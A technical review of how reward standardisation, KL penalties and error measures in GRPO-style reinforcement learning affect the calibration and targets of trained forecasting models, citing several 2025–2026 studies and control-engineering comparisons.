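The original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, a step called standardisation. Every rollout in a group has the same divisor, but that divisor depends on the outcome, because the same forecasts earn more widely spread rewards under some outcomes than under others. Standardisation can therefore change the target even when the reward is a strictly proper score.

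The table shows an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two rollouts that report 0.65 and 0.75. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of 0.65 | Advantage of 0.75 | Standardised, 0.65 | Standardised, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.03 | +0.03 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | +0.07 | −0.07 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

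Suppose an event has a probability of 0.70 and the forecaster reports either 0.65 or 0.75. Both reports are 0.05 from the truth, so their average Brier scores are equal. Compared with 0.65, the higher report gains less when the event happens than it loses when it doesn't, and this exactly offsets the event's greater frequency. Standardising the rewards makes the gain and the loss the same size, so training favours 0.75 because the event happens more often than not.

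### The tilted target

Ye and colleagues give the general result for questions with any number of outcomes. Write $q(k)$ for the true probability of outcome $k$ and $S(p,k)$ for the reward of report $p$ when $k$ occurs. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation, across rollouts, of the rewards under outcome $k$. Trainers also add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In a very large group, the average standardised advantage of report $p$ is

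$$\sum_k \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\,\big[S(p,k)-\mu_k\big].$$

Up to a constant factor, the same score would give this average without standardisation if the outcome probabilities were

$$\tilde q(k)=\frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}.$$

The update therefore pushes the model towards $\tilde q$ instead of $q$. The two are equal only if the rewards have the same spread under every outcome. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the spread leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged at any group size.

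A second argument in the same paper also holds for small groups. If a trainer multiplies the Brier reward by 10 whenever the event happens, the best report for an event with a probability of 0.1 rises from 0.1 to 0.53. But the factor of 10 cancels when the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, the two rewards therefore produce the same standardised advantages and the same training run, even though their best reports differ.

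### Yes-or-no forecasts move towards certainty

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first derived the yes-or-no version of this reweighting in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. The reweighting reduces to a simple formula if the group is large, $\epsilon$ is negligible, the score is smooth, and all the rollouts report probabilities close to some value $p$, with a small standard deviation $s$.

If the event happens, the reward rises with the report at a rate of $(1-p)\,w(p)$, where $w$ is the score's weight function. If it does not happen, the reward falls at a rate of $p\,w(p)$. The two standard deviations are therefore about $(1-p)\,w(p)\,s$ and $p\,w(p)\,s$. Substituting them into the formula for $\tilde q$ gives

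$$\tilde q=\frac{qp}{qp+(1-q)(1-p)}.$$

The weight function cancels, so the Brier and log scores push the model towards the same target. The target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model already reports 0.7, the target is 0.845. Once the model reports 0.845, the target becomes 0.927, and once it reports 0.927, the target becomes 0.967. The target keeps moving towards 1, or towards 0 if the true probability is below 0.5.

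The formula gives the true probability when the current reports centre on 0.5. A model that starts out undecided therefore moves towards the true probability at first, then past it. This agrees with a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, who estimated the advantages for an event with a probability of 0.7 using groups of 1,000 reports. With reports spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, the standardised advantages were close to the true ones. With reports concentrated around 0.7, standardisation overvalued overconfident reports, and more so when the reports were already extreme. The pattern was similar for the log and Brier scores. Bereket and Leskovec conjectured that other strictly proper scores would behave the same way, and the cancellation of $w$ supports this for smooth scores when the rollouts are close together.

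Under the same assumptions, a rollout's standardised advantage is the number of standard deviations by which its report exceeds the group's average, with the sign reversed if the event does not happen. Averaging over outcomes multiplies that number by $2q-1$. The expected reward under absolute error also has a slope of $2q-1$ in the report, so the best report is 0 or 1. Training on the Brier score with this normalisation therefore pushes reports towards 0 or 1, even if the designer chose the Brier score to avoid that.

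### Point forecasts move towards the median

The same thing happens when the forecaster reports a number. Mean demand for the spare part is 13 units and median demand is 0. The table compares rollouts that report 12 and 14 when the reward is negative squared error.

| Demand | Probability | Advantage of 12 | Advantage of 14 | Standardised, 12 | Standardised, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | +26 | −26 | +1 | −1 |
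| 10 | 0.3 | +6 | −6 | +1 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | −174 | +174 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Without standardisation, the rare orders for 100 units balance the other days, and the model keeps forecasting 13. Standardisation makes each day count equally, and since a lower forecast scores better on 90% of days, the forecast falls. It keeps falling below 10, because 60% of days have no sales, and ends near 0.

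Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that standardisation keeps only the sign of the reward difference when a group has two rollouts. Except in ties, the forecast closer to the outcome therefore gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the reward uses squared error, absolute error or Huber loss. The median result follows because the median is at least as close to the outcome as any rival forecast at least half the time, so on average it does no worse than any of them.

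Larger groups require an approximation. Assume that the rollouts follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, that the group is large and that $\epsilon$ is negligible. When the outcome is $y$, the standard deviation of the squared errors is $s\sqrt{4(m-y)^2+2s^2}$. The average push on $m$ is then zero when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m-Y}{\sqrt{(m-Y)^2+s^2/2}}\right]=0.$$

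If the rollouts are close together compared with their distance from the outcome, the fraction is nearly +1 or −1. The condition then balances the probabilities above and below $m$, which gives the median. If the rollouts are very spread out, the denominator barely varies and the condition gives the mean. For the spare part, the target is 9.6 units when $s$ is 100, 4.0 when $s$ is 10 and 0.6 when $s$ is 1. This resembles Huber loss, except that the spread of the rollouts sets the threshold, which shrinks as training narrows the policy.

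Quantile loss also stops working as intended. At a level of 0.8, its target for the spare part is 10. If the rollouts all lie on one side of the outcome, every reward in the group has the same penalty per unit of error, and normalisation cancels it. The model then moves towards the median instead, and the shop ends up stocking nothing.

### Measured effects on calibration

Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO with three methods that do not divide by the standard deviation: GRPO without standardisation, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). RLOO uses the mean reward of the other rollouts as the baseline. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. The reward in every run was the log score.

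The first experiment used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The forecaster was a very small model that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. In the second experiment, the forecaster was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained to predict results from a large gene-editing experiment. It had to give the probability that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The test questions were about genes whose suppression it had not seen in training.

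The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting forecasts into ten bins. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when a forecast above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
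| GRPO without standardisation | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

In the artificial experiment, standard GRPO ended up reporting the highest available probability for categories above 0.5 and the lowest for those below it. The size of the error also fits the derivation. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, those above 0.5 average 0.75, so reporting 0.99 for all of them gives a gap of 0.24, and the lower half gives the same gap.

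Extreme reports also lose information about which events are more likely. If one category has a probability of 0.55 and another 0.95, standard GRPO reports 0.99 for both. The area under the ROC curve measures how well forecasts rank events that happen above those that don't, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one. On the artificial questions, it was 0.75 for standard GRPO and 0.82 for the other methods. On the gene questions, it was 0.69 for standard GRPO and 0.72 for the other methods.

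Limiting how far each update could move the model did not cause the problem. In the artificial experiment, standard GRPO had the same calibration error with one update per batch of rollouts as with ten limited updates. The gene comparison somewhat disadvantages standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other methods, but took standard GRPO's checkpoint from the same step, although its validation reward had started falling much earlier. An earlier checkpoint would probably have had a lower calibration error.

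Ye and colleagues tested standardisation on GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, using the Brier reward and the log reward. For each reward, they ran two training runs that differed only in whether the trainer divided by the standard deviation. After 39 training steps, they scored four forecasts for each of 797 question-date pairs and gave invalid outputs the worst possible score.

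| Reward | Standardised | Invalid outputs out of 3,188 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

These Brier scores are sums over all outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2. In the paper's main results, the untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. So the standardised runs made the model worse than it was before training, and about as bad as a forecaster with no information.

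Invalid outputs explain more than half of the gap in the Brier pair. Each one counts as a score of 2, so the standardised run's 121 invalid outputs add about 0.076 to its average. Without them, the two runs score about 0.714 and 0.672. The log pair is cleaner evidence because its two runs had similar numbers of invalid outputs and still differ by about 0.094 when these are removed.

The accuracy of the most likely answer did not differ significantly in either pair (p-values of 0.099 and 0.114), so a team that tracked only accuracy could miss the problem. Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into components and found that most of the deterioration came from worse calibration. The standardised models were more confident, but about as good at separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The significance tests cover variation across evaluation questions but not across repeated training runs,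 so two pairs of runs can't establish the exact size of the effect.

*EmoCaliber* (2025) reports the same problem in a model that identifies emotions in images and states its confidence. Training with standard GRPO and a Brier-type reward produced confidence estimates concentrated above 0.9. The fix removed standardisation and also replaced the reward with one based on the log-likelihood, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone.

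### When standardisation makes forecasts less confident

With more than two outcomes, standardisation can also flatten a forecast. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and all the rollouts report values close to these. The rollouts differ only in the probability they give the first outcome, and each splits the rest evenly. Under the Brier reward, a small increase in the first probability raises the reward by 1.8 times the increase if that outcome occurs and lowers it by 1.2 times the increase otherwise. The average change is 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0. Standardisation makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the average becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and training lowers a probability that was already correct. The tilted target is about 31%, 35% and 35%, which gives the most likely outcome the lowest probability.

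Ye and colleagues prove that the target becomes sharper, or at least no flatter, if the rewards vary less under the more likely outcomes. The three-outcome example has the opposite pattern. The forecasts in Ye and colleagues' own runs became too sharp, although the test questions had almost eight possible outcomes on average.

The theorem also assumes that every rollout on a question has the same evidence, but in their system each rollout runs its own searches and can find different evidence. The real rewards also include penalties for badly formatted answers, which affect the standard deviation. The target changes whenever the policy changes, so the formula describes the direction of the next update, not where training will end. Bereket and Leskovec's experiments suggest that the effect does not require very large groups, since they used only four rollouts per question for the gene predictions.

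### What standardisation is for

Standardisation became popular in training on mathematics problems, where the correct answer is fixed. A given set of rollouts can then receive only one set of rewards, so the divisor changes how strongly the model learns from each problem but not which answer is best. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a success rate of $u$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{u(1-u)}$. Dividing the gradient by it gives

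$$\frac{\nabla u}{\sqrt{u(1-u)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{u}\,\big).$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that standard GRPO raises an arcsine function of the success rate rather than the success rate itself, which gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems. The divisor, the standard deviation of the rewards, is 0.22 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.5 for one it solves half the time.

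Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as an adaptive step size. They prove that the curvature of a problem's objective, which limits how large a step is safe, is at most a fixed multiple of the reward variance, so larger steps are safe on problems with low variance. In tests on school and competition mathematics, standardising within each problem worked better for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than using one divisor for all problems or none. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. The proof assumes fixed correct answers, and the test problems have them, so neither shows that standardisation helps when outcomes are random.

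A forecaster could still benefit from some control over the size of the rewards. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), normalisation within groups makes training less sensitive to the reward's scale. It also prevents questions with large errors from dominating the update. But it can magnify trivial differences when rewards are graded. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training a recommender. If only one list in a group contains an item that one of 40 people chose, that list can receive the same advantage as one containing an item that all 40 chose. Similarly, if a group consists of two forecasts, 0.70 and 0.71, the better one receives an advantage of +1, just as it would if the difference were large.

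The recommender study also describes a divisor calculated from the whole batch. In forecasting, this would keep most of the control over scale with little tilt, because one question's outcome barely changes the standard deviation of a large batch.

For a yes-or-no question, the trainer can also calculate the rewards the rollouts would have earned under the other outcome, because the score needs only the report and the outcome. Dividing by the average of the standard deviations under the two outcomes gives a scale that is specific to the question but does not depend on what happened. In the first example of this section, the divisor would be 0.05. The report of 0.75 would get +0.6 if the event happened and −1.4 if it did not, which again average zero. This follows from the formula for the tilted target, but it would need testing in real training runs.

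Removing the division is simpler. Turtel and colleagues do this in their 2026 study to keep the training signal on the scoring rule's original scale.

### When subtracting the mean also changes the target

The guarantee for subtracting the group mean requires each rollout's reward to depend only on its own forecast and the outcome. It fails when the reward also depends on the other rollouts, as when a trainer rewards a group for matching an entire distribution. Gao and colleagues show that a rollout then loses advantage whenever it raises the others' rewards. If the reward includes a bonus for differences between pairs of rollouts, the expected update keeps only a fraction of the bonus:

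$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

where $G$ is the group size. The fraction is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half.

Suppose each rollout's CRPS-based reward is its negative absolute error plus half its average distance from the other rollouts. If the trainer subtracts the group mean and uses groups of eight, the distance term has only 3/7 of its proper weight. For the spare part, the best policy then reports 0 about 73% of the time and 10 otherwise. It never reports 100, although demand reaches 100 on one day in ten. With groups of two, the best policy always reports 0.

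Gao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the range of answers people give to opinion surveys. With two rollouts per question, mean-centred GRPO converged on the most common answer, and the squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they credited each rollout with the change it made to the group's average reward, the error fell to 0.08. Park and colleagues also use this kind of credit, so the problem does not affect their method in the same way.

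### The KL penalty depends on the reward's units

A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ also shifts the target. Because the reward has units and the divergence does not, a fixed $\beta$ has a different effect when the reward changes from degrees Celsius to degrees Fahrenheit, or from the Brier score to the log score.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for squared error. If the original model's forecasts follow a normal distribution with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and the true mean of the outcome is $\mu$, the optimal policy is also normal. Its mean is

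$$m^*=\frac{\beta\,m_0+2s_0^2\,\mu}{\beta+2s_0^2}.$$

The optimal policy is therefore centred between the original forecast and the true mean. If the original model forecasts a temperature of 20°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, the true mean is 23°C and $\beta$ is 2, the centre is 21.5°C. Converting the forecasts and outcomes to Fahrenheit multiplies every squared error by 3.24. If the data, the penalty and $\beta$ stay the same, the centre moves to 72.1°F, or 22.3°C, which is 0.8°C warmer. The formula also holds when the penalty covers all the text a language model writes, provided that the reward depends only on the final number.

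Changing the scoring rule has a similar effect. For reports $p$ close to the true probability $q$, the log penalty is about

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{2q(1-q)},$$

while the Brier penalty is $(p-q)^2$. The log penalty is therefore about twice as large for a probability of 0.5 and 50 times as large for a probability of 0.01. With the same $\beta$, a model trained on the Brier score stays closer to its starting point, especially for rare events. Take an original model whose reports centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an event with a true probability of 0.7. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the most likely report after training is about 0.63 under the Brier score and 0.66 under the log score. An experiment that compares the two rewards at the same $\beta$ is partly comparing two strengths of penalty.

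A small $\beta$ does little harm. Bereket and Leskovec used 0.001 with the log score in their gene experiment, and their models without standardisation were well calibrated. In the example above, that value would move the most likely report only from 0.7 to 0.696. The penalty is also less useful in forecasting. Ge and colleagues explain that trainers often add it to stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, whereas most forecasters learn from recorded outcomes.

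Standardisation solves the problem of units, because multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the standardised advantages unchanged apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. But adding a KL penalty does not restore the true probability as the target. Standardisation still pushes the forecast towards 0 or 1 when the model reports the true probability, so any stopping point depends on $\beta$ and the original model as well as on the event. In the gene experiment, all the models had the same KL penalty, and the one trained with standardisation still became severely overconfident.

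## How the measure affects convergence and stability

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the target. If a trainer leaves out the division for that reason, the size of each update depends on the raw rewards, and therefore on the shape of the error measure. Under squared error, forecasts that miss by 0.1 and 0.2 differ in reward by 0.03, while forecasts that miss by 10 and 10.1 differ by 2.01. Under absolute error, both differences are 0.1.

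### Large and small errors

If two rollouts give forecasts on the same side of the outcome, with errors of $e$ and $e+d$, their squared errors differ by $2ed+d^2$. When $d$ is small compared with $e$, the first term dominates, so the advantages grow in proportion to the error. The absolute errors of the two forecasts differ by $d$, however large $e$ is.

Suppose a model's forecasts follow a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 1, and their centre starts 100 units from a fixed outcome. Under squared error with a learning rate of 0.1, an average update moves the centre 20% of the remaining distance to the outcome. The steps therefore shrink as the centre approaches the outcome, and it is within 1 unit after 21 updates. Under absolute error, the steps have a constant length until the centre is close to the outcome. Steps of 0.2 units would take 495 updates to get within 1 unit.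 Steps of 5 units would take only 20, but the centre would then jump back and forth across the outcome. Absolute error therefore needs a learning rate that falls during training.

Random outcomes make the training signal noisy. Mean demand for the spare part is 13 units, with a standard deviation of about 29. If the model reports 10, squared error pushes the report upwards on average, but the push from a single day can be anywhere from −20 to +180. The average push reaches twice its standard error only after about 380 days of data. If the large orders were for 1,000 units instead of 100, reaching that threshold for the same 3-unit error would take about 40,000 days. Under absolute error, the target is 0, and a report of 3 would reach the threshold in about 96 days with either order size, because each day's push is +1 or −1.

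However, absolute error is less noisy than squared error only for some distributions of outcomes. Detecting a small error in the forecast takes about 57% more questions with absolute error than with squared error if outcomes follow a normal distribution, but half as many if they follow a Laplace distribution.

Switching to another measure with the same target does not reduce this noise. For every measure in Savage's family, when the rollouts are close together, an outcome $y$ pushes a report $x$ by $\phi''(x)(y-x)$. The factor $\phi''(x)$ depends only on the report, so it scales the average push and the noise equally. For example, the measure $y\log(y/x)-y+x$ gives a less extreme loss on a 100-unit day than squared error does, but that day's push relative to other days is the same under both measures. The factor matters when a batch mixes questions with different reports, because it sets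 how much each question counts.

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper scores for probabilities. On a single yes-or-no question they have the same ratio of signal to noise, but they weight questions differently. Suppose a batch contains seven questions with forecasts around 50% and one event that happened after the model gave it about a 1% chance. If the two rollouts on each question are one percentage point apart (0.50 and 0.51, or 0.01 and 0.02), the surprising event supplies 83% of the total advantage under the log score and 22% under the Brier score.

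### One large error in a batch of eight

Error measures for numeric forecasts can weight the questions in a batch even more unevenly. Suppose a trainer updates a model on eight questions at once, with two rollouts per question. On the first seven questions the rollouts miss by 1.5 and 2.5, and on the eighth they miss by 49.5 and 50.5. Under squared error, the advantages are ±2 on each of the first seven and ±50 on the eighth, so the eighth supplies 50/64, or about 78%, of the total advantage magnitude. Under absolute error, every advantage is ±0.5, and the eighth question supplies 12.5%.

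The effect on the direction of the update can be even larger. If the gradients for different questions point in unrelated directions and have equal length per unit of advantage, the combined gradient under squared error is almost parallel to the eighth question's gradient, with a cosine of 0.994, compared with 0.35 under absolute error. The next batch may contain a different large error and move the model in another direction.

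Each of the usual remedies has a drawback. For each treatment, the table shows the eighth question's share of the total advantage and the forecast the model would learn to give for the spare part.

| Treatment | Share of the eighth question | Forecast for the spare part |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, unchanged | 78% | 13 |
| Rewards cut off at −100 | 0% | 3.3 |
| Huber loss, threshold 10 | 42% | 4.4 |
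| Absolute error | 12.5% | 0 |
| Limit on the batch's gradient | 78% | 13, if batches are very large |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | 78% | 13, if batches are very large |
| Smaller steps | 78% | 13 |

Cutting off rewards at −100 gives both rollouts on the eighth question the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. For the spare part, the best report becomes the mean of the days without large orders. Huber loss keeps some of the signal but also lowers the forecast. Whether a lower forecast is acceptable depends on whether the large values should count. Standardising within each question would give all eight questions equal weight but would also move the target towards the median.

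Gradient clipping limits the length of the batch's gradient, which shortens the entire update without changing any question's share of it. The seven ordinary questions alone would produce a gradient about 5.3 units long, and the eighth raises the length to about 50. With a limit of 5.3, the ordinary questions in this batch move the model only about a tenth as far as they would without clipping. Clipping can also change the forecast that training moves toward, because it shortens the gradients of batches with surprising outcomes the most. With one question per batch and a very low limit, every update would have the same length, and the forecast would move to the median.

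Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has a similar effect. The large error raises the divisor from 2 to 17.8, which shrinks the ordinary advantages from ±1 to ±0.11. In a large batch, one outcome barely changes the divisor if the score is bounded, but with squared error, one error of this size would still raise it from 2 to 2.7 in a batch of 800 questions.

Smaller steps make the forecast steadier without changing its target, but they use more data. If the model moves its forecast for the spare part a tenth of the way towards each day's demand, the forecast will fluctuate around 13 units with a standard deviation of 6.7. If it moves a hundredth of the way, the standard deviation falls to 2.1, but covering half the distance from a bad starting point takes 69 days instead of 7. This is a serious drawback for a team that can use each question only once.

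A single bad rollout can also disrupt training within a question, and changing the optimiser may not fix this. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO with their bounded reciprocal reward did better than four recent variants (DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO and SAPO) with the unbounded negative error. They did not run the variants with the bounded reward, so the comparison does not show whether that combination would help further.

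### An early case with the Brier score

Turtel and colleagues (2025) ran into several of these problems at once. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with the negative Brier score as the reward. For each Polymarket question, they drew a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second set of experiments, they added the machine-written questions.

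The test set contained 1,265 questions, all posed after the last training question had resolved. Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose markets were originally scheduled to close before the dataset was built, since selecting questions that happened to resolve early could reveal the answer. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove questions whose news articles contained later information.

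Turtel and colleagues compared standard GRPO, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and ReMax, which they describe as subtracting a learned baseline. They also compared these with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Both GRPO versions used four rollouts per question and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and ReMax used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. All runs capped the gradient norm at 1. The researchers note that leaving out the division is much safer with the Brier score, which has a fixed range, than with an unbounded error.

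Standard GRPO without further safeguards put 39.3% of its predictions below 10% or above 90%, often at exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and the model's output described the probability as "almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. GRPO without the division put only 7.9% of its predictions in those ranges, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments.

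The team responded with what they call guard-rails. A separate scorer lowers the reward for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text or a missing explanation, and can raise it for a good explanation. It also cuts off inputs beyond 16,000 characters. With these measures and the larger dataset, 13.1% of predictions were extreme, and gibberish became rarer but did not disappear. These penalties don't change which probability earns the highest expected reward, as long as they depend only on the text and not on the predicted probability.

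| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models in the table used the larger dataset. The ReMax ensemble beat o1 by a statistically significant margin, while GRPO without the division fell just short of doing so. This is weak evidence for ReMax itself, because combining seven forecasts usually lowers the Brier score. ReMax trained on only the 10,000 market questions, without an ensemble, had a Brier score of 0.199, the best of the methods trained on that set.

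In a simulation with one-share bets on every test question, the ReMax ensemble earned $52 on a total cost of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Its bets on these questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A model can therefore add information to market prices even when its Brier score is much worse than the market's.

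Later teams, including Turtel's own, have trained larger models and often left out the division. Han and colleagues point out that the 2025 model received a fixed set of news, so it never learned to look for evidence. In their live system, the model must search the web at least once before each forecast, and the reward for the forecast also trains the search.

### What an unusable answer should cost

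A language model sometimes fails to give a readable probability, and the trainer must choose a reward for those responses too. Turtel and colleagues describe a strict penalty of −1, the worst possible Brier reward, and a soft penalty of −0.25, which is the reward a 50% forecast receives. They assign the strict penalty to training and the soft one to evaluation, but they also describe −0.25 as a training reward that avoids collapse.

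The soft penalty gives an unreadable answer a reward of −0.25, which leaves the model little reason to answer. On a question with an even chance, an honest forecast of 50% also earns −0.25. The untrained model's average Brier score was 0.215, so its answers earned only 0.035 more on average than no answer. Any forecast more than 0.5 away from the outcome earns less than an unreadable one. If three rollouts forecast about 70% and the event does not happen, training on the soft penalty reinforces a fourth rollout that failed to answer.

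The strict penalty removes this incentive but can obscure the differences between valid forecasts. Suppose three rollouts forecast an event at 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72, a fourth is unreadable, and the event happens. With a penalty of −1, the valid forecasts get advantages of +0.215, +0.228 and +0.239, so the worst forecast's advantage is 90% of the best's. With a penalty of −0.25, it is 54%. Without the unreadable rollout, training would discourage the forecast of 0.68. The strict penalty therefore trains formatting much more strongly than forecasting until invalid answers become rare.

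An unbounded measure makes it harder to choose a penalty for unreadable output. For the spare part, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 861, so with a penalty of −1, a model would score far higher by writing nonsense than by forecasting well. Because the error has no upper limit, a valid forecast can score worse than any fixed penalty. The penalty is easier to set when the reward is bounded. Zhang and colleagues, for example, keep the accuracy reward between 0 and 1 and subtract 0.5 for a formatting violation.

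A default reward of zero can also be dangerous. Turtel and colleagues mention that a formatting error in their text scorer's output "zeroes the reward". If that zero replaced a negative Brier reward, it would equal the reward for a perfect forecast. The zero presumably applies only to the scorer's own contribution to the reward, but a team copying the design should check.

### Why forecasts drift towards 0% and 100%

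Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that training on outcomes can lead to forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data (epochs). They cite a 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, but its reinforcement-learning runs made only one pass, and it links the extreme forecasts to normalisation within each question. The three possible causes (training on outcomes, repeated passes and normalisation) have different remedies.

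A model that sees a question again after training on its outcome can memorise the answer, and its best response is then to report 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem for events that happened before the model's original training data ended, since a model that remembers the result doesn't need to search or reason. Memorisation would make forecasts much more accurate on repeated questions than on new ones. It probably explains the severe overfitting that Turtel's team saw when they repeated questions, but not the difference between their single-pass runs.

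In live training, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet, so it cannot have memorised the outcomes. Han and colleagues report that three open models improved in accuracy, probability scores and calibration over successive rounds of live training. Outcome rewards therefore do not always ruin calibration, although a few rounds cannot show what happens after very long training.

Another possible cause is the luck in each question's single outcome. Under a proper score without standardisation, this luck averages out, so it scatters forecasts around the true probability instead of steadily pushing them towards 0 or 1. The scatter can still look like overconfidence. If a model moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each outcome on a long series of similar even-chance events, its forecasts will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With steps of a hundredth,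 the standard deviation is about 0.035. More questions and smaller steps reduce the scatter.

The optimiser is the best-supported explanation for the early drift. Turtel's two GRPO runs without guard-rails differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation, and the share of extreme forecasts was 39.3% with the division and 7.9% without it. Memorisation and noisy outcomes should have affected both runs. The result agrees with the theory of the tilted target and with later experiments by Bereket and Leskovec and by Ye and colleagues. However, each setting was run only once, and Turtel's team do not give the share for the untrained model.

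Lee and colleagues suggest early stopping, which limits any of these effects but does not remove their causes. Some events are nearly certain on the available evidence, so Lee and colleagues go too far in treating extreme forecasts as a likely sign of poor searching and reasoning. A better test is whether events given a 99% probability happen about 99% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also propose using market prices to reduce noise. If a trainer scores forecasts by their squared distance from the average of the price and the outcome, the noise from the outcome falls by half, but the target moves halfway to the price. With a true probability of 70% and a price of 60%, the model learns to report 65%. A price from after the question date can do better. Their example is a question posed in December about whether a spaceflight will happen by June, with an important test in February. Suppose the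 chance of success is 50% in December and moves to 80% or 20% after the test, with equal probability. If the later price is accurate, it still averages 50%, but its variance is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the final outcome, so a trainer would need only about a third as many questions for the same precision.

### Quadratic and absolute rewards in control

The most direct comparisons of squared and absolute error as rewards come from control engineering. In their 2014 conference paper *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška trained a controller to swing a small robot arm from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. The reward penalised the arm's distance from the desired angle and its speed. They tested three versions of the reward, which used the squares, the absolute values or the square roots of these quantities. They trained the controller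 50 times with each version, and each training run had 200 two-second trials.

| Reward | Average final error, radians | Rise time of the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.142 | 20 seconds |
| Absolute | 0.045 | 60 seconds |
| Square root | 0.249 | learning unstable |

The quadratic reward left the arm about 8 degrees from the desired position, compared with under 3 degrees for the absolute reward. Engel and Babuška explain that squaring penalizes high speeds heavily and small final errors very little. The algorithm also discounts later rewards, so the small penalties for holding the wrong position never add up to enough to offset this imbalance. In a typical run, the first ten time steps accounted for over 90% of the total quadratic penalty and about 60% of the absolute one.

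They could not explain why the quadratic reward learned faster. Part of the difference may come from how they plotted the results, with each learning curve in units of its own reward. The quadratic total improves sharply as soon as the largest errors disappear, even if the arm still stops in the wrong place. The curves settled in almost the same time, 136 seconds for the quadratic reward and 142 for the absolute one.

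Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, found the same pattern in simulated driving. Replacing the quadratic reward with an absolute one reduced the final error from 27 cm to 0.29 cm for a controller that kept a safe distance from the car ahead, and from 2.3 cm to 0.0055 cm for one that moved a car into the next lane. However, the absolute reward also made the control jerkier, with sharp peaks in the change of acceleration or wheel angle.

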